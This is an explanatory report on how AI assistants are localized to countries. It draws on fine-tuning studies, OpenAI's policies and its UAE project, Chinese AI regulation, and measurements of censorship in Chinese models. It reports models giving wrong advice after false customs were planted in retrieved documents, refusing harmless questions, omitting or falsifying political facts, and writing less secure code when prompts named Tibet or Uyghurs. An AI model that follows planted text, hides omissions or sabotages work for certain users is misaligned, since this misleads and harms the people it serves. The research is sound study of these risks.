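| | Customs | 70.4 | 5.7 | 71.9 |
| | Customs and corrections | 70.1 | 85.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 63.9 | 16.8 | 83.7 |
| | Customs | 73.9 | 4.0 | Not reported |
| | Customs and corrections | 71.5 | 87.6 | 36.0 |
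| Qwen-3.5-27B | None | 73.7 | 40.8 | 84.1 |
| | Customs | 78.2 | 15.3 | Not reported |
| | Customs and corrections | 76.8 | 92.4 | 21.0 |

Training on customs improved the models' advice by 4.5 to 11.8 points when the prompt named only the country. But the trained models resisted a false statement in only 4% to 15% of cases, because they had also learned to follow whatever was in the prompt.

Even before this training, a false claim in the prompt often led the models to give wrong advice when they could have given the right advice without it. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false sentence inside the untrained Llama and Gemma, the models gave the right advice in 89% and 86% of the cases they had answered correctly from the country alone. How often the models resisted the claim depended on how the prompt presented it. If it came from "a guide to local customs", all three untrained models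 resisted it less than 8% of the time. If the user added "I am not sure this is right", they resisted it in 43% to 91% of cases.

This is worrying for any assistant that retrieves local documents. A ministry that wanted the assistant to tell users that good citizens never criticize officials in public could publish a guide to local customs that says so and wait for the assistant to retrieve it. The ministry would not need access to the model's weights.

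The corrections raised resistance to between 85% and 92%, and worked about as well for eight countries that the researchers had left out of the training. But when the prompt stated a true custom, the corrected models followed it 5 to 7 points less often than before any training. Their handling of genuine requests worsened more. They did what the person asked in only 21% to 36% of cases, compared with 75% to 84% for the untrained models, because they had learned to treat any departure from custom as a mistake.

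An internal dissenter departs from custom on purpose. If the woman in request A says she has decided to decline the match, an assistant with this training might respond to her wish by correcting her about how marriages work in Pakistan. The result may not carry over to a user's own life, because the requests in the experiment came from characters in short scenes about etiquette. But an assistant would fail her badly if it confused "people here don't do that" with "you shouldn't do that."

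Arif and colleagues found a partial solution for Llama. They added 4,491 requests to the training data, each with an answer that did what the person wanted and mentioned the usual custom. Llama then followed all the genuine requests in the test. Its resistance to false statements fell by only about three percentage points when the prompt named the country, but it fell from 80% to 67% when the prompt did not. The requests all had a similar form, and the researchers did not test false claims worded as requests.

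### What the experiments did not test

None of these tests measured whether the models still refused dangerous requests after training, and a company should not assume that they would. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), Choi and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to express particular values were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without that training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Survey answers are much more benign than insecure code, but the GPT-4o result shows that narrow training can change behaviour far outside its subject.

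The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and several date from 2024. A leading commercial assistant might learn local customs with less damage. There are hints of this in the results, since the largest model in *The Culture Within* resisted false statements best, and training worked on Bielik but not on the smaller Qwen. These models differed in other ways too, so size may not be the reason.

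Zhang and colleagues trained one model on data from 14 countries, and Arif and colleagues trained one on data from 67, which may have led the models to blend the countries together. A company might do better by training a separate add-on on a large amount of good material from one country, though the results Adilazuarda and colleagues got from add-ons trained on survey data are not encouraging.

The largest gap is between playing a survey respondent and advising a user. A model that learns to say "very important" when it plays a Nigerian answering a question about God may still give a Nigerian user the same advice about her marriage as before, or its advice may change in ways that wouldn't show up in any survey score. To find out, researchers would have to give the model request A before and after training.

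### Prompts compared with training

Before training an assistant on local customs, a company can tell it where the user is. In the experiments by Arif and colleagues, naming the country improved the untrained models' advice by 14.5 to 22.8 points. Training on customs afterwards added less. When the prompt gave both the country and the true custom, 93% to 96% of answers were good. When it gave only the country, no model reached 79%, even after training.

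Prompts also did well in tests by Adilazuarda and colleagues, where three models that could already follow instructions identified offensive posts slightly better with a one-line description of the culture than after training on survey answers (30.0 against 28.0 for Llama, 40.4 against 39.2 for Gemma and 49.1 against 48.5 for Qwen). Adding NormAd to the training data raised Llama's score well above its prompted score, but did not do the same for Gemma or Qwen.

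*Cultural (In)Competence*, a related study by Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), tested whether models could tell which stereotypes people recognize in the United States, the Netherlands and China. Prompts in Dutch or Chinese tended to help. Further training on general instructions in the local language reduced false alarms, but adding more of this training did not reliably improve the results.

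Prompts also have serious weaknesses. A false custom in the prompt cut the share of good answers to between 16% and 43%, so a careless line about local values can be worse than none. A prompt can also undo safety training. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) reports that Llama's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.57 when the prompt gave it a deliberately harmful persona. Two methods that included further training lowered the score to 0.25 and 0.18.

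Training may still be worthwhile where a model knows little about a country, because nobody can list every custom in a system prompt. But mistakes introduced by training are harder to find and correct than mistakes in a prompt. Bielik's developers could easily detach the whole American add-on, but they could not remove only the part that worsened its answers about older Chinese people. They would also not know anything was wrong unless they had tested the model on such groups. If a system prompt contains the line "Daughters in Pakistan accept their parents' choice of husband", a reviewer from Lahore can see that it is false of many women and delete it.

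## How companies adapt assistants to countries

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on adapting ChatGPT to different countries. The news site Semafor reported the same day that the company was building a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI promises in its policy that localization will not change the balance of facts, but that promise may not apply to a version built for a government.

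### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI makes some commitments for every deployment, including those it builds with governments under its OpenAI for Countries programme. It rules out helping with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also says it will not let anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, and it promises to protect users' privacy.

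OpenAI also says that people using its own consumer products should have easy access to reliable safety information. It promises that localization may change an answer's tone but not the substance or "balance" of its facts. An answer to the student in request C would break that promise if it had nine true sentences about the monuments and one mentioning that people had died. The assistant must disclose legally required omissions and identify anything it adds, so if a ministry supplied a paragraph about the protest, the assistant would have to label it.

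The October 2025 *Model Spec* states that localization should never override any rule above guideline level, the lowest of its five ranks, "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this exception, which the policy only implies, a law can change which facts a consumer sees, as long as the assistant discloses the change.

OpenAI seems not to have changed these rules since then. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026. The first mainly added principles for users under 18. The second dealt with teenagers again, false premises in users' questions, and how assistants describe their own abilities. Neither note mentions localization, although both updates included small edits that the notes do not list.

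*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates one of OpenAI's promises more narrowly, saying that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in first-party deployments such as ChatGPT. A slant from fine-tuning would not break that promise as worded, though it would break the broader one about localization. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* describes, partly because training can teach them things nobody intended. Outsiders would still have to test a localized version to find out what it does.

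### Estonian schools and the Emirati government

The only localized version OpenAI names in its policy is for students in Estonia. It adapts ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for schools and universities, to the local curriculum and teaching methods. Estonia's education ministry leads the project through the AI Leap foundation, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* reports that ChatGPT Edu reached more than 30,000 Estonian students, educators and researchers in its first year. A study with the University of Tartu and Stanford will follow 20,000 students to measure how AI affects their learning.

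The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonian scientists helped develop the product, which is meant to produce self-directed learners. A pupil who wants the solution to an equation might get a hint instead. This restriction is meant to help the pupil learn, and it doesn't favour family or state over the pupil's own views.

Estonia's school AI initiative, AI Leap, relies on global models, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, because only about a million people speak Estonian. Estonia still wanted control over AI in its schools. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak argues that if the country does not steer AI in schools, private companies will.

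The Emirati project sounds much more political. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version of ChatGPT was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One unnamed person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line, but OpenAI may never have agreed to that.

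Both governments wanted an assistant that suited national aims, but only Estonians can vote out their government if they dislike the result. The UAE does not even allow political parties. OpenAI had nevertheless made the UAE its first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a program that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as "rooted in democratic values". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had already objected to treating a government's wishes as its people's. "You can't conflate governments and humans", she said in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, adding that human rights belong to humans.

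### Whether the objectivity promise covers the Emirati version

It probably doesn't, because the promise is for consumers and the Emirati version is for officials. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer promises, but does not require them to. It reasons that users can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. An official whose ministry provides one approved assistant may not have that choice at work, or may not realize that the two versions differ.

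A developer can also switch objectivity off with an explicit instruction, because it is a user-level default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the person asking may not know about the instruction. If G42 or a ministry counted as the developer, it could tell the assistant to give the monarchy's view of a foreign war. The rule against lying is also user-level, so a developer can override it too, although OpenAI warns that some uses of its models to deceive people violate its separate usage policies.

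The duty to disclose omissions ranks higher, and no developer or user can override it. But it applies to content that a law requires OpenAI to leave out, so the assistant would have to disclose less about what it omits to follow a political line that the government customer prefers.

The remaining limits, chiefly the bans on manipulation and on eroding civic participation, apply to every deployment. Their effect depends on how officials use the assistant. A press office that wants its drafts to match government policy is asking for what most employers would want. But if the same version answered citizens' questions about a jailed critic by presenting the government's account as neutral fact, OpenAI would find it hard to deny that this was manipulation. The limits are too general to settle cases between these two.

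The Estonian students appear to be in the same formal position, because ChatGPT Edu is also a product for organizations. Nothing suggests that Estonia wants a political slant. Still, OpenAI's strictest promises do not seem to cover its own example of localization.

### The UAE project since February

OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi has grown, but the political version has not appeared in the public announcements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) lists four agreements from 2 November, covering the state oil company ADNOC, the sovereign investor Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi government, and a five-year partnership with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary.

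The government agreement makes regulations machine-readable so that AI systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that a pilot already handles food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Hardly anyone would object to this kind of localization, since importers are better off knowing which regulation a shipment has broken.

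*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior official who said that the partnership began early in the year. The timing fits Semafor's report, but the two projects may not be the same. OpenAI may have finished the version that Semafor described, changed it or dropped it. The Inception42 agreement could matter more than the permits because it covers education as well as government and business, and a political line would do more harm in a history lesson than in a customs office. The UAE, like Estonia, is also in the first group of countries in OpenAI's schools programme.

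### What other companies have done

Much of what the public knows about other companies' regional settings comes from incidents. In an answer to a user in February 2024, Google's Gemini wrote that some experts had called the policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, fascist. A minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law, and Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem. The next month, Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about the coming elections in India and in other countries voting that year. Meta's assistant also declined some questions about the Indian election and sent users to the election commission's website.

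These refusals were at least visible. They also show that a company can treat countries alike by using the more cautious setting in all of them. An Indian voter who wanted to compare two parties' records got no help, and neither did a voter in a country whose government had not complained.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, provides an example close to request C. On 4 June 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, image searches for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, returned nothing for users in the United States and Europe. Microsoft blamed human error. A year later, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Bing was omitting the names of Chinese political figures from search suggestions in North America. A company that restricts content in one country can evidently apply the same restriction elsewhere by accident.

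Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had fewer restrictions and met resistance from governments. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the assistant generated insults about President Erdoğan. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images of real people, the social network X said it would stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing in countries where such images are illegal. This regional limit protects individuals from abuse and has little to do with communal harmony.

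The French company Mistral has treated regional adaptation as a product. In 2025 it released Mistral Saba, a model trained on material from the Middle East and South Asia and intended to handle Arabic, several Indian languages and local cultural references better than general models do. Mistral's claim of better cultural knowledge does not establish how the model would advise, for example, a daughter who disagrees with her parents.

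PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a broader test by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board gave ten commercial models seven requests involving criticism of both restrictive and permissive governments, including requests for pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. PBS reports a risk that chatbots will reinforce governments' limits on speech, even beyond those governments' borders. An assistant could therefore be reluctant to help the worker in request B even if nobody had designed a regional setting for the worker's country. However, the seven requests cover a narrow range of what people ask.

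### A regional model built with public money

A government can also pay for a model of its own. SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of models from AI Singapore, a national research programme. In late 2023, Singapore announced S$70 million for a wider effort to build language models for the region. The first SEA-LION models were trained from scratch, but later ones were adapted from open models from companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. The family covers eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer, Thai and Tamil.

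AI Singapore has argued that existing models are biased in cultural values, political beliefs and social attitudes because so much of their training text comes from rich Western countries. It says it aims to represent Southeast Asia's languages and cultures better, which is different from giving harmony more weight. Its intended users include Catholic Filipinos, Muslim Indonesians and Buddhist Thais, so no single weight would suit the whole region.

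Researchers connected with the project have tried to measure whether models understand local expectations. *Kalahi* (2024), a set of 150 questions written with native speakers, tests whether models can identify suitable responses to situations that Filipinos commonly face. The best model tested answered 46% correctly, and native speakers 89%. The gap suggests that the models of 2024 lacked a good deal of local knowledge. However, the questions have one set of approved answers, so a Filipino who rejects the usual response on principle would be marked wrong.

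AI Singapore also warns on its model pages that it has not trained the models for safety, and tells developers to do that themselves. A bank in Manila and a ministry in another country could download the same model and set very different limits on their assistants. Public funding for the models therefore gives the public little control over how assistants built on them treat dissent.

### How search engines and social networks withheld content

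Companies withheld content by country long before chatbots. In January 2006, Google opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, that left out results the government objected to. *The New York Times Magazine* reported that year that Google's engineers had put a computer inside China and had it try one foreign site after another. When the national firewall blocked a site, they added it to Google's list. Google was inferring what officials wanted from what they blocked, without a statute or court order for each page. When it removed results, it told users in a notice at the bottom of the page.

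In January 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search site, after a cyberattack that partly targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. That March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, although China's firewall could still block what they found there.

Until January 2012, when Twitter removed a post, it removed it for everyone. That month it introduced a way to withhold a post in one country, showing users there a grey box in its place, while leaving it visible elsewhere. It sent many of the legal demands it received to a public archive. Twitter first used this method that October, when it hid a neo-Nazi group's account in Germany at the request of the police.

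### Visible gaps and silent rewriting

A user who sees Twitter's grey box knows that something is missing and can ask a friend abroad what it was. Researchers can count the boxes and compare them with the demands in the archive without knowing beforehand what the government wanted to hide.

An assistant can rewrite its answer without leaving a sign that anything was omitted, because it composes the whole text itself. When a search engine removes a page, it still shows other people's pages, which may refer to the missing one.

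How a company adapts its assistant affects whether it can keep a promise to disclose omissions. A filter that deletes a paragraph from a draft can insert a notice in its place. If a model has learned through fine-tuning never to write the paragraph, there is nothing to delete, so the company would have to train it separately to recognize when it has left something out. According to Albergotti, OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT for local markets. The company could still compare the adapted model's answers with the global version's to look for facts omitted without a notice.

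Notices also have drawbacks. If they appear too often, people stop reading them, as they do with cookie banners. Their wording can also frighten people. Albergotti gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. The user gets a message that the request violates the law. A teenager who reads this may think that asking was a crime. A notice that the company has left out information because of a particular law would be more accurate, and less likely to stop the teenager from asking anyone else.

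### A restricted service or none

Google defended its Chinese site, google.cn, in 2006 by arguing that censoring some results went against its mission less than providing no useful service. Its ordinary site was slow and unreliable from inside China. Google.cn was a great help to someone looking up a medicine, and its censorship did little harm to someone looking for a banned newspaper, because the firewall would have blocked the newspaper anyway.

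Critics reply that compliance invites further demands. When Google reconsidered its position in 2010, it cited the attack and efforts over the previous year to further limit speech on the web. Four years of cooperation had not secured a stable arrangement. But China might have tightened its controls whatever Google did, and Google's leaving did not loosen them. Mainland users mostly turned to Baidu, a domestic search engine under the same censorship.

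Twitter's experience is also mixed. Turkey made few demands before 2014, then became the largest source of them. The tool for withholding posts made complying easier, but mass protests and a corruption scandal in 2013 had also given Turkey's government new reasons to want posts removed. In Pakistan, Twitter reversed itself. In 2014 it withheld posts that an official had called blasphemous, then restored them a month later because the authorities had not explained the legal basis further.

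In May 2023, after Twitter restricted posts in Turkey just before an election, its owner, Elon Musk, defended the restrictions by saying the choice was between limiting some tweets and having the whole service slowed down. Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, answered that Wikipedia had refused to remove articles, fought the resulting ban in court and won. Wikipedia's case shows that a company has options besides complying or disappearing, but readers in Turkey had no access to the site from April 2017 to January 2020, and the victory depended on a court willing to rule against the government.

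A company's decision to stay in a country depends partly on what it would lose by leaving, and OpenAI would lose a lot by leaving the UAE. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that the UAE might help with a further $50 billion that OpenAI was seeking. OpenAI also planned a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi. A company with this much at stake will find it harder to refuse the next demand than one with little to lose, though none of this proves that investors influence what ChatGPT says.

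Even without a restricted assistant, some people would still have access to AI. Albergotti points out that people in countries with strict censorship can run open models on their own devices, and he expects governments to have more trouble controlling AI than social media. That helps users who have a good enough phone and know what to install, but many others would be left with whatever the government permits.

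The argument from availability justifies, at most, the restrictions a company must accept to stay in a country. The position in the UN Guiding Principles is similar. OpenAI told Semafor that it would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. If that version can operate legally, a second version with the monarchy's political line has to be justified on other grounds, such as a government's ordinary right to decide how its own staff write official documents.

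### The forbidden protest under OpenAI's rules

If the student in request C asks what happened at the protest, the answer depends on whether the law requires silence or officials only prefer it, and on which product the student is using.

If a law forbids stating the facts, the assistant may leave them out and say so. OpenAI wants the notice to name the type of information without disclosing the content, which is hard to do. The student could infer from "information about casualties" that people were hurt, but would learn almost nothing from "historical information." The assistant must also avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions, and they can hardly form one about a massacre without knowing that it happened. If the law banned the notice as well, OpenAI could not both keep its promise and answer the question. Safety-critical information stays available in any case, so if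 police were detaining visitors to the square that week, the assistant should warn a student who planned to go.

A consumer's position is stronger if officials merely want silence. The smooth account of the square's architecture breaks OpenAI's rule against lying, which also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An open refusal less clearly breaks the rules. The Tiananmen example illustrates the principle "No topic is off limits", which is only a guideline, and OpenAI lets localization override guidelines. But elsewhere in the *Model Spec*, OpenAI treats refusing to discuss controversial topics as a way of steering users, so it probably intends to rule out such refusals. It could make this clear by ranking the principle higher.

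The student may well be using a school account, which changes the result again:

| Product | A law forbids the facts | Officials prefer silence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT account | Omission allowed, with a notice in each response | No misleading account; an open refusal is doubtful |
| School or ministry subscription | The same notice | OpenAI encourages administrators to keep answers objective but does not require it |
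| Another organization's product built on OpenAI's models | The same notice | The developer can order a slanted answer, within the limits on all deployments and the usage policies |

A student with both a school account and a personal account could ask the question on both and compare the answers. A student with only the school account would need a reason to suspect that the answers differ.

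## Assistants built under laws that protect social order

OpenAI can train one model for the whole world and add a filter or a notice where a country's law requires one. A company that offers an assistant to the public in mainland China has to satisfy the government before release, and the rules cover the assistant's training data as well as its answers.

### What Chinese law requires

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires companies to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of twelve ideals, which includes harmony but also freedom and democracy. The article also prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social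 stability. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, and the next requires companies to prevent discrimination based on race, faith, sex, age and other characteristics.

The government says it aims to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. Many of the rules serve those aims in ways few people would object to. Someone could use a chatbot to write thousands of convincing rumours about an ethnic minority, and international law also requires states to prohibit incitement to ethnic hatred. But the phrase "harming the nation's image" is much broader. A true account of a massacre harms a nation's image, so the government can treat the answer that the student in request C needs as a threat to order.

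These laws hardly affect Request A. Article 4 mentions respect for social mores, but the technical standard that lists the risks companies must control includes gender discrimination and not disobedience to one's parents. China's civil code also forbids relatives from interfering with a person's freedom to marry. An assistant could follow these rules closely and still help a woman refuse the match, because they mainly protect the state's order.

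The worker's open letter in request B is harder to classify. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring crowds together. If AI companies apply the same rule, an assistant might help with a complaint about local officials but refuse to add a time and place for a protest.

Under Article 14, companies that find users doing something illegal with their service must act against them, keep records and report them to the authorities. It's unclear whether asking about a forbidden protest would count, but a student who is unsure may decide not to ask.

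### How companies test a model before release

Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This standard lists 31 risks, starting with eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. Companies need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly, and three banks of test questions, which they update monthly:

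| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum checked by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that probe the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The test questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and a model that refused 16 out of 300 would fail. A bland answer is therefore the safest response to a sensitive question that isn't on the list to refuse. The smooth account of the square's architecture contains none of the 31 risks and isn't a refusal. Under the standard, companies should improve accuracy, which it defines partly as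 agreement with "mainstream perception", but none of the three pass marks depends on whether an answer left out something true. The Interim Measures don't require a notice of omissions either.

Companies write the questions and run these tests themselves. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft, notes that the standard is legally only a recommendation, but that the authorities also run their own tests before approving a model. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to aim for a 97% refusal rate because provincial regulators often expect more than the standard requires. According to Financial Times reporting summarized by The Decoder, many official test questions concern politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and an employee of one AI company said testing took months.

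### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The standard took effect in November 2025, two months after rules that require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An amended Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the law's new article on AI commits the state to supporting innovation and strengthening supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies. A general AI law is on the legislature's work plan.

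The regulator has also written rules for assistants that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules have been in force since July and combine content limits and safety assessments with protections against addiction and extra safeguards for children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

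Enforcement has grown too. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a national campaign removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and penalized over 49,000 accounts. The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children, and the published examples included face-swapping accounts and sexually explicit chatbots. The report doesn't break down the total by type, so it's impossible to tell how much of the removed content was political. In a similar campaign in 2025, the regulator openly praised companies for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately.

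### Protecting groups and protecting officials in Turkey and Singapore

Other countries also restrict assistants and their users in the name of public order. A law that protects groups from incitement is very different from one that protects officials from criticism.

In July 2025, a Turkish court issued an order against Grok's vulgar insults to President Erdoğan. The ruling mainly protected an official, although the court cited public order. News reports said that Grok had also insulted religious values and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that such special protection for a head of state conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights.

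Obscene abuse adds little to political debate, and xAI could reasonably have stopped it in every country. The court blocked particular posts and did not tell the company how to train its model. But Turkish prosecutors have also used the insult law against journalists and ordinary critics. A company that wanted to avoid another order might train its assistant to say nothing unfavourable about the president, which is far more than the court required.

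Singapore's harmony laws mostly protect groups. Under the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act of 1990, and a similar law on race that Parliament passed in February 2025, the government can order people to stop spreading material that stirs up hostility between communities. Inciting religious or racial hatred is also a crime. An assistant in Singapore could help the worker complain about local officials but refuse to turn the letter into an attack on their religion. It could reasonably do the same in Norway.

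These laws cover speech about the government as well as speech about groups. As passed in 1990, the religious harmony law also let a minister restrain a religious leader who used sermons to excite "disaffection" against the government, although no minister had issued a restraining order under it by 2019. A separate law from 2019 lets ministers order corrections to statements they consider false, including statements that could reduce public confidence in the government. The original statement usually stays online beside the correction, so readers can compare the two.

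### Refusals, omissions and false statements

An assistant can keep the facts from the student in request C by refusing to answer, leaving them out or stating something false. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*), Pan and Xu measured how often four Chinese and five American models did these things when asked 145 questions about Chinese politics. Most concerned events that the government had censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, or Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The researchers asked nearly all the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

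BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which failed to convey the key facts. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek, 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan's low figure may be misleading, because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its replies, including refusals, then about 21% of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate (8.32 ÷ 39.77).

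This measure combines omissions with false statements. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a clean space, and never mentioned the national firewall. Another answer falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some models disputed the question instead. One replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.

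The false answer about Liu may have been an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about him, since American models also made mistakes. The omission looks more deliberate, but the study probably missed many like it. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that she was a journalist and that the authorities arrested her, so it would presumably have passed without giving the reason for her arrest.

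These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese models may have learned from already censored text, or their makers may have had less money and computing power. Pan and Xu tested both explanations. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology can't explain most of it. Censored Chinese text should have less effect on answers in English. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that censored text isn't the main cause either.

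ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often. But it was developed at a university, which might explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause but that their study doesn't prove it. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products.

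Refusals also extended to harmless questions. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, a question that a tourist would not have recognized as political. It may have refused because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the US Department of Commerce's standards agency, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

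TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated the party's misleading claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, so "four times as many" sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. The evaluators also had a political interest in the result. The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying the report makes clear that "American AI dominates". The finding agrees with Pan and Xu's, but because the American agency tested only for Chinese narratives, its results don't show whether American models repeat American ones.

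### Chinese and English prompts in newer models

Language mattered more in recent tests than in Pan and Xu's. The same US agency tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The agency had expanded its questions since testing DeepSeek V3.1, so the two models' figures are not comparable.

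*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested whether Chinese models bring official positions into answers about other countries. The researcher asked four models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The subjects ranged from food to political opposition. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party.

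The table shows how often material about China displaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

These figures are tentative because the researcher asked each question only once in each language, and Claude, an American model, scored the answers. The models also ran on a service that passes requests to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions. Still, Kimi and DeepSeek answered questions about food and geography normally, so the problem did not affect every answer about China. Questions about Taiwan were an exception. When asked about the island's national cuisine, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

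It isn't clear why English answers are so much freer, since under the technical standard companies are supposed to test every language their service supports. Regulators may check Chinese more thoroughly, or companies may have fewer politically approved English examples to train on. Whatever the cause, an Estonian who asks the same model about Estonia's opposition in Chinese and in English might get two quite different accounts.

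### Insecure code for a client in Tibet

Political training might also affect nonpolitical work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of a short instruction about the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, and another language model rated the security of the code.

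Severe flaws appeared in 19% of the answers when the instruction named no client, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The company also found significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

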